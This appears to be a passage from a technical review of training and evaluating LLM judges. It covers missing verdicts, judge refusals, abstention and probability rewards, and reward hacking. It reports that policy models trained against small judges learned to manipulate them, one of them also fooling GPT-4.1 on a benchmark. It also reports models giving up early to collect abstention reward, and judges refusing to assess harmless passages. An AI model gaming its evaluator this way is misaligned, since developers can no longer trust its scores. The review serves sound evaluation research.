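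Sahoo and Shenk suggest repairing their reward by adding credit for a right answer. Even a small credit would make an essay that ends with the right answer score higher than the same essay without an answer. For a bare "Answer: Yes" to score as well as a long essay, the credit would have to exceed about 2, because the bare answer scores −1.1 on style and the trained model's outputs average about 1.0. They also suggest penalizing a missing answer by at least 0.5 and capping the length reward at a length below the token limit.

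Another of their suggestions is to put the answer first, so that the token limit can't cut it off. In a judge, however, this has the drawback seen with YuFeng-XGuard, because an explanation written after the verdict can't improve it. A higher token limit avoids that trade-off.

### Four reasons for a missing label

A program that finds no "safe" or "unsafe" in a judge's output can't tell why. The reasons call for different treatment:

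| What happened | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | The judge reaches a verdict but leaves the box empty | Formatting failure |
| Permitted "unclear" or tie | The rules allow "unclear" for a reply in the wrong language | Verdict |
| Hedging | The text leans towards "safe" without giving a label | No verdict |
| Refusal from safety training | The judge declines to assess a harmful text | Refusal, listed separately |

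"Unclear" can be the most informative label available. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each reply "refused", "complied" or "unclear", using "unclear" for replies that were incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language. In the final data, 273 of the 400 Somali replies were unclear. Leaving them out would make the models look much safer. For example, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate in Somali would rise from 60% to 86%.

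Answering "UNCLEAR" can be a formatting failure if the instructions don't allow it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges for *JudgeSense*, a benchmark that asks for each judgment in two different wordings. Some judges wrote "UNCLEAR" when the instructions asked for yes or no, or for a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted these outputs as malformed.

Hedging is harder to score because one output can contain both an abstention and an answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told DeepSeek-V3 that it would lose 5 points for a wrong answer to a salary problem and none for "I don't know". The model gave "I don't know" in the required format as the safest choice, then added "But if forced to choose..." and a wrong number. A scoring program records an abstention if it reads the first formatted answer and an error if it reads the last.

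### Judges that decline to read harmful text

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals can carry over when such a model is used as a judge. In Dahir's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies. Dahir labelled these by hand. Twelve were in English and 22 in Somali, so leaving them out would have removed more Somali replies than English ones from the comparison.

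Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found a more systematic gap while testing a Brazilian-Portuguese model for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the reply contained, and the program averaged the other four without warning. They then found the same gap in eight of their earlier reports. Every model lost the same two questions, so the comparisons between models were still even, but the safety scores were based on a third fewer questions than readers would have assumed. They recommend publishing the judge's refusal rate for each question.

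Models can also refuse to judge harmless material. One JudgeSense task asks which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19 research. In 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, refused 249 times and produced 168 malformed outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A program that counted Sonnet's refusals as formatting errors would report a failure rate of 41.7%, compared with 22.4% when refusals are excluded.

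JudgeSense's main measure is how often a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude any pair of judgments that contains a refusal, because if refusal counted as a label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score. Excluding these pairs can also skew the score, since a change of wording can itself trigger a refusal. For Sonnet on the COVID-19 task, they calculate that the true agreement could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on the missing verdicts.

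None of these researchers trained a judge, but their findings matter for anyone who builds a guard model from a safety-trained chat model. If the model refuses to assess a certain kind of text in every rollout, GRPO gets no signal from those rollouts, and the refusal can survive training. These may be the texts that the guard model is supposed to catch. The obvious precaution is supervised training on labelled examples of such texts before GRPO, since it doesn't depend on the model producing a verdict by itself.

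### Training a model to abstain

Abstention is useful when a judge abstains on the cases it would get wrong, because an operator can then pass those cases to a stronger model or a person. Instructions alone rarely produced useful abstention in the 11 general models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The prompts offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical questions, no model ever abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On harder science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with the largest.

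Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the reward. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −L. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. The training problems were logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The solver has to work out which of five to seven islanders are liars, so a random guess almost never succeeds.

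With L = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Wrong answers fell from 15% to below 2%. The penalty for an unreadable output was half the penalty for a wrong answer, so abstaining was always better than producing an unreadable output.

Higher penalties made training less stable. With L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. If each rollout had a 3% chance of containing an attempt, 22% of groups would still have had at least one. Attempts at easy puzzles were often right, so this was apparently enough for the model to recover. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

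A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, learned the same trade-off on competition mathematics. The figures below are percentages, and unreadable outputs count as wrong answers.

| L | Answered | Right when answered | Right overall | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 87.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 85.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 81.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 65.6 | 95.8 | 62.9 | 2.8 |

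A penalty of 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and reduced the share of right ones by less than one percentage point. Comparing the totals suggests that the model trained without a penalty would have been right on only about 14% of the questions that this model skipped. For L = 10, the same estimate is 75%. Skipping questions with a 75% chance of success still maximizes the expected reward at L = 10, because answering is better than skipping only when that chance is above 91%.

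Some abstentions were less well judged. In 44 abstentions on logic puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the stated reason was time or effort in 59% of cases and the puzzle being too hard in only 23%. On one puzzle, the L = 10 model followed the same steps as the model with no penalty, which always solved it, but stopped just before the solution. A reward for abstaining can therefore teach a model to give up early as well as to recognize its likely errors.

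The abstentions were still useful for deciding which model should answer. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics question from the most cautious model to the least cautious until one answered. This method got 90.0% of the questions right with an average of 1.6 queries per question. The model trained without a penalty got 88.5% right with a single query and 91.1% with a majority vote over 16 queries. An operator could arrange a small judge, a larger judge and a human reviewer in the same way.

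However, the developer has to choose the penalty before training. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

### A verdict with a probability

If a judge states how likely its verdict is to be right, the operator can choose the threshold after training. Damani and colleagues developed a reward for this, which Mohamadi and colleagues describe and test. It uses the Brier rule, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With q for the stated probability and y equal to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

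reward = y − (q − y)²

If the verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 when the judge states 70%, 0.25 when it states 50%, and 0.30 when it states 100%. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the judge states the accurate probability.

This reward doesn't encourage refusal. A judge that reports the true probability p that its label is correct gets an average reward of p², which is never less than the 0 it gets for giving no verdict. Even when both labels are equally likely, it averages 0.25. Because the average reward grows with p, the judge does best by choosing the more likely label.

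GRPO can also learn from groups in which every verdict is right, because the stated probabilities differ. But dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly right and wrong verdicts push the stated probability, and the Brier rule depends on that ratio. If the judge states about 90%, a wrong verdict should push that number down nine times as hard as a right verdict pushes it up. In a group whose verdicts are all right or all wrong, the division makes the two pushes equally strong. If most groups are like this, a judge that is right 70% of the time will drift towards stating 100%.

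A developer who uses this reward should therefore skip the division. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to state their confidence and found that skipping the division worked better.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with the Brier-style reward and compared it with their separately trained models on the same mathematics questions. For each penalty, they accepted the Brier-style model's answer only if its stated probability reached the threshold. The figures are percentages of questions.

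| L | Threshold | One model with probabilities: right / wrong / abstained | Model trained for this L: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 |

At L = 1 the two approaches are close. At L = 10 the separately trained model's share of right answers is 20 points higher, and its share of wrong answers is almost the same. The stated probabilities are also coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changes almost nothing, but going from 83% to 91% removes almost half of the remaining answers. An operator who wanted a 30% abstention rate might find no threshold that gives it.

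These experiments used mathematics, and a judge with two labels may behave differently. It might benefit more, because reasoning makes the probabilities of its label tokens unreliable, as Chegini and colleagues found. A number trained with the Brier rule could be easier to threshold.

The developer also has to decide what the number should mean. Suppose a judge returns "unsafe" in nine out of ten samples for a certain kind of text but is right only 60% of the time. The Brier rule trains it to state 60%. Liu and colleagues mainly want the number to match the model's consistency, which here would be 90%. They add a smaller set of rewards for accuracy, format and agreement with the true success rate, then have another model turn the numbers into phrases that express doubt. Phrases may suit a person reading the judgment, but a threshold for blocking messages has to be based on the true success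 rate.

### Reporting missing verdicts

Anyone who tests a judge should report its commit rate, its accuracy when committed and its overall accuracy, because each can mislead by itself. A judge that guesses on every input has a perfect commit rate, and one that answers a single easy question and skips the rest can have perfect accuracy when committed. Low overall accuracy can mean bad judgment or missing verdicts. For Sahoo and Shenk's model, the three figures are 10.9%, 65.7% and 7.2%, and the last alone would suggest that the model is nearly always wrong. If a longer token limit restored the missing answers, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 7% to 96%.

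The same caution applies to any average over incomplete outputs. According to the ICML abstract, 89.3% of the trained model's citations were implausible. That figure appears to come from an average that counted every output without a citation as zero. In the later text, Sahoo and Shenk report that all 12 case names their program found passed the plausibility check, though the check doesn't test whether the cases exist.

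A guard model's three figures are most useful when listed separately for safe and unsafe texts. Suppose a guard model gives a verdict on 70 of 100 unsafe replies and flags 63 of them. Its recall is 90% on the replies it judged but only 63% overall. If the operator's software lets replies through when there is no verdict, 37 unsafe replies reach users. If the software blocks those replies instead, only 7 get through, but it also blocks every safe reply that the guard model failed to judge.

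## When the trained judge becomes another model's reward

The judges discussed so far labelled fixed texts. A developer can also use a judge's verdicts as the reward for training another model on tasks such as writing stories or giving advice, where no program can check the answer. The judged model then adapts to the judge. If the judge overrates some kind of output, training makes the model produce more of it.

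A fixed test set can easily miss this problem. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of text that makes up one output in 1,000. The mistake lowers the judge's test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a small test set may contain no examples of it. But during training, the judged model writes hundreds of thousands of outputs, and GRPO reinforces the few that the judge overrates.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. If a share π of outputs show the behaviour, and their reward is g standard deviations above the alternatives in the group, the log-odds of the behaviour grow in proportion to g × π × (1 − π). If g stays constant while a behaviour rises from 0.1% of outputs to 90%, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes 88% of the time, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes less than 3%. A judge can therefore seem to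 work well for most of a training run and then fail within a few steps.

### Training models to please a judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, studied this in a controlled setting. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and treated its scores as correct by definition. It scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9, across a wide range of user requests. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

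The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and score. They then went through GRPO with the reward

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

and −1 for an invalid score. GRPO mainly fixed formatting. After supervised training, 5% to 10% of outputs were malformed, often because they repeated themselves without end, and GRPO reduced this to less than 1%.

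Liu and colleagues then used each judge's scores to train three other models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the small judge and the reference judge scored each model's answers to 1,000 new requests.

With non-reasoning judges, most of the models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model has learned to exploit the judge instead of getting better at the task. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

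When the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters provided the reward, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and stayed high. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked, so its high scores did not mean that the problem was solved. The growth formula predicts such a late, sudden rise for a rare behaviour with a high reward.

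The reference judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative answers, and changing the instructions further didn't help. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama model scored 89.6% there on creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, within a point of OpenAI's o3.

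The reasoning judges' failure was worse in one respect. The reference judge detected when models exploited the non-reasoning judges, but it gave high scores to models that had learned to manipulate a reasoning judge.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without first showing them the reference judge's reasoning. The table compares several judges, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

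| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference scores of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| GRPO only, 4B | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reference reasoning, then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | Rose and stayed high |
| Reference reasoning, then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | Rose and stayed high |

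The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO alone and the 4-billion-parameter judge that had seen the reference reasoning agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, but they produced opposite results when used as rewards. The judge given criteria that the reference judge wrote for each request had the highest agreement in the table, but it was exploited like the other non-reasoning judges.

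Judges that reasoned at greater length also did better. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter versions of the reference reasoning. A judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning was exploited more than one that averaged 200, and neither did as well as the one that averaged 982.

They conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be an effective reward. A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge may copy the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the same outputs manipulate both. Both explanations predict high scores from the reference judge, and only an assessment that doesn't depend on it, such as ratings by people, could distinguish between them.

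### Thinking judges against answer-only judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about reasoning. The task was writing short stories. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It picked correctly for 79% of new pairs.

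They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to match its choices, using supervised fine-tuning for the answer-only judges and GRPO for the thinking judges. They then used each judge to train a story-writing model through online DPO, in which the model writes two stories for every prompt and learns to favour the one the judge prefers.

The thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on a fixed set of story pairs, but the answer-only judges worked better as rewards in seven of eight matched settings. The reference judge rated the best version of each model 126 Elo points higher on average when the model had been trained with an answer-only judge rather than a thinking one, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. More training could also make a judge less useful as a reward. One thinking judge worked better as a reward after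 250 steps of GRPO than after 300, even though it was less accurate at 250 steps (79.2% against 82.3%).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges with GRPO alone, and Liu and colleagues found that such judges were exploited too. In both studies, the most successful judges worked most like the reference judge, which reasoned at length in Liu and colleagues' study and gave only an answer in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their answer-only judges may share preferences with their reference judge. Their thinking judges also differed from the answer-only ones in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

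A different language model compared the best stories from both kinds of training and chose those from the answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Highly rated stories could still be formulaic. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run had the same opening line.

Raychev and colleagues tried to reward consistency between answer orders, as J1 does. They gave correct verdicts a bonus if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. Within a group, the bonus doubled the reward of either every correct rollout or none, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled it.

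### Which errors the judged model takes over

A judge's errors don't all spread in the same way. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges were ordinary language models that stated how likely an answer was to be correct, and Yue and Vance chose the threshold for accepting it. They completed 814 training runs.

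When a judge accepted a single wrong answer during training, the model memorised it, but this had little effect on other questions. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model they were used to train 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, the error spreads to new questions of that kind. The training set for one Llama model had 750 questions, of which 17 were about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The model answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former capitals that were outside the training set and that it had answered correctly before training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue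 and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training hadn't erased most of the answers.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 former capitals. They used a threshold that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The model refused 5% of new former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

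A developer could easily miss such a loss. Models trained with strict judges refused questions they could answer about as often as models trained with the answer key plus random rejections (25.5 per 100 against 26.6), but concentrated those refusals in a few categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

Yue and Vance recommend checking for this before training. The developer has the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counts the rejections for each kind of question. After training, the developer counts the model's refusals the same way. A chatbot trained with a guard model could in principle stop answering questions on harmless topics through this process, but one attempt to test a refusal task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

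Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, transferred little correct knowledge, adding about one corrected answer per 100 new questions. A judge may therefore be unnecessary for teaching a model when to abstain. Yue and Vance also rewarded models for giving an answer that appeared in at least 20 of 32 samples taken from the same model before training, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. This worked about as well as the answer key in five of six cases. In the sixth, the untrained model was often confidently wrong and needed a stricter threshold.

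### Do larger judges help?

Every study that varied the judge's size found some benefit from a larger judge. In the story-writing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model did best with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, so it can help to use a judge larger than the model it trains. Among thinking judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

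*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured exploitation on school mathematics, where an answer key can expose it. The judges saw a problem and a solution, answered yes or no without reasoning, and had no special training. The table shows the results of using these judges to train a model with half a billion parameters, which initially solved 33% of new problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
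|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but families differed so much that size alone is a poor predictor. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting more wrong answers than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. None of the judges detectably improved the small model's accuracy, and neither did rewarding correct answers directly. A model three times the size gained 5.4 points from rewards based on the answer key but made no detectable gain from the judges' rewards.

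The accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step of the solution is right until the final sum, which is given as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted this solution.

These results may not hold for trained judges. Wang cites a study by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues in which more accurate judges of mathematics were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning.

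### Making the judge answer first

Using several judges, another common suggestion, did badly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou had a Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained it with DPO on the verdicts. An output format that left little room for reasoning kept the model's accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 65% of them on average. When Zhou used that unanimous vote as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

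When the judge had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. If the judge's answer is independent of the model's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%.

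Zhou also used a stricter version as a reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs. This is strong evidence for the method on tasks where a program can compare final answers and the judge can usually find the right one. On programming problems, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It is also unclear what a judge should commit to before reading a story or a piece of advice.

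How much a model can exploit a judge also depends on the model's accuracy. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed that accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which is 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy and 16 points for one with 84%. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the acceptance rate was 8.6 points higher.

### Beam: an early collapse and later repairs

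Reflection AI dealt with these problems when it trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To make Beam's conversation more helpful, the company trained it with GRPO on a judge's comparisons between its answers and fixed answers from other models. The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better.

Pointwise scores were less useful because they bunched together, as J1's did, and covered only about a quarter of the range within each group. *QUEST* (2026), a report on training research agents, describes a more extreme case, in which pointwise scores were close to the maximum about half the time. Its developers switched to comparisons with a stronger model's answers. A pairwise reward works only if the judged model sometimes wins and sometimes loses, and theirs lost almost every time, so the comparisons gave no usable signal either. Reflection AI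 had the opposite problem when the comparison answers were too weak.

With Reflection AI's first training recipe, the model improved briefly, then collapsed as it exploited its judge. The second recipe used stronger judges and stronger comparison answers, but improvement stopped early. The third also corrected specific exploits, and scores in the company's automated comparisons rose throughout training.

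The final recipe subtracted a penalty for length because the judge preferred longer answers. Two other graders lowered the reward for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise, and for withholding an answer without good reason. Reflection AI reports that these graders reduced the follow-up questions, but it reports no comparison with and without the length penalty. A length penalty can address only exploits that make answers longer, and in Zhou's experiment the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter during training.

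There is even less evidence that penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point helps. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with their largest non-reasoning judge, and none prevented the exploitation. In the story-writing experiments, the weakest of five settings for the corresponding DPO coefficient gave the best ratings.

Every two weeks, Reflection AI also collected new human judgments of answers to 200 to 300 prompts from the latest versions of the model, and used them to recalibrate its judges. This addresses the weakness of a fixed test set, since the judges have to match people's opinions on the kind of text the model currently writes. People's priorities also shifted as the model improved, from complete answers toward focused ones.

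Fresh labels plausibly help, but Reflection AI didn't test their effect separately. It changed several things between runs and doesn't report a run without fresh labels. It also recalibrated the judge used in its automated comparisons by searching for a better prompt, so Beam isn't a direct test of retraining a judge on new outputs.

Some exploits required a simpler reward. Reflection AI first scored answers to factual questions on five levels, giving confident correct answers more credit than hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection AI then replaced the five levels with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and told the judge to treat hedged answers as abstentions.

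The best evidence that Beam's conversation improved comes from human raters, who preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, a rival open model, 56.3% of the time. The automated comparisons had predicted 56.5%. A second language model would have been a weaker check. GPT-4.1 had no part in training Liu and colleagues' Llama model, yet it ranked that model's manipulative answers above those of much larger models.
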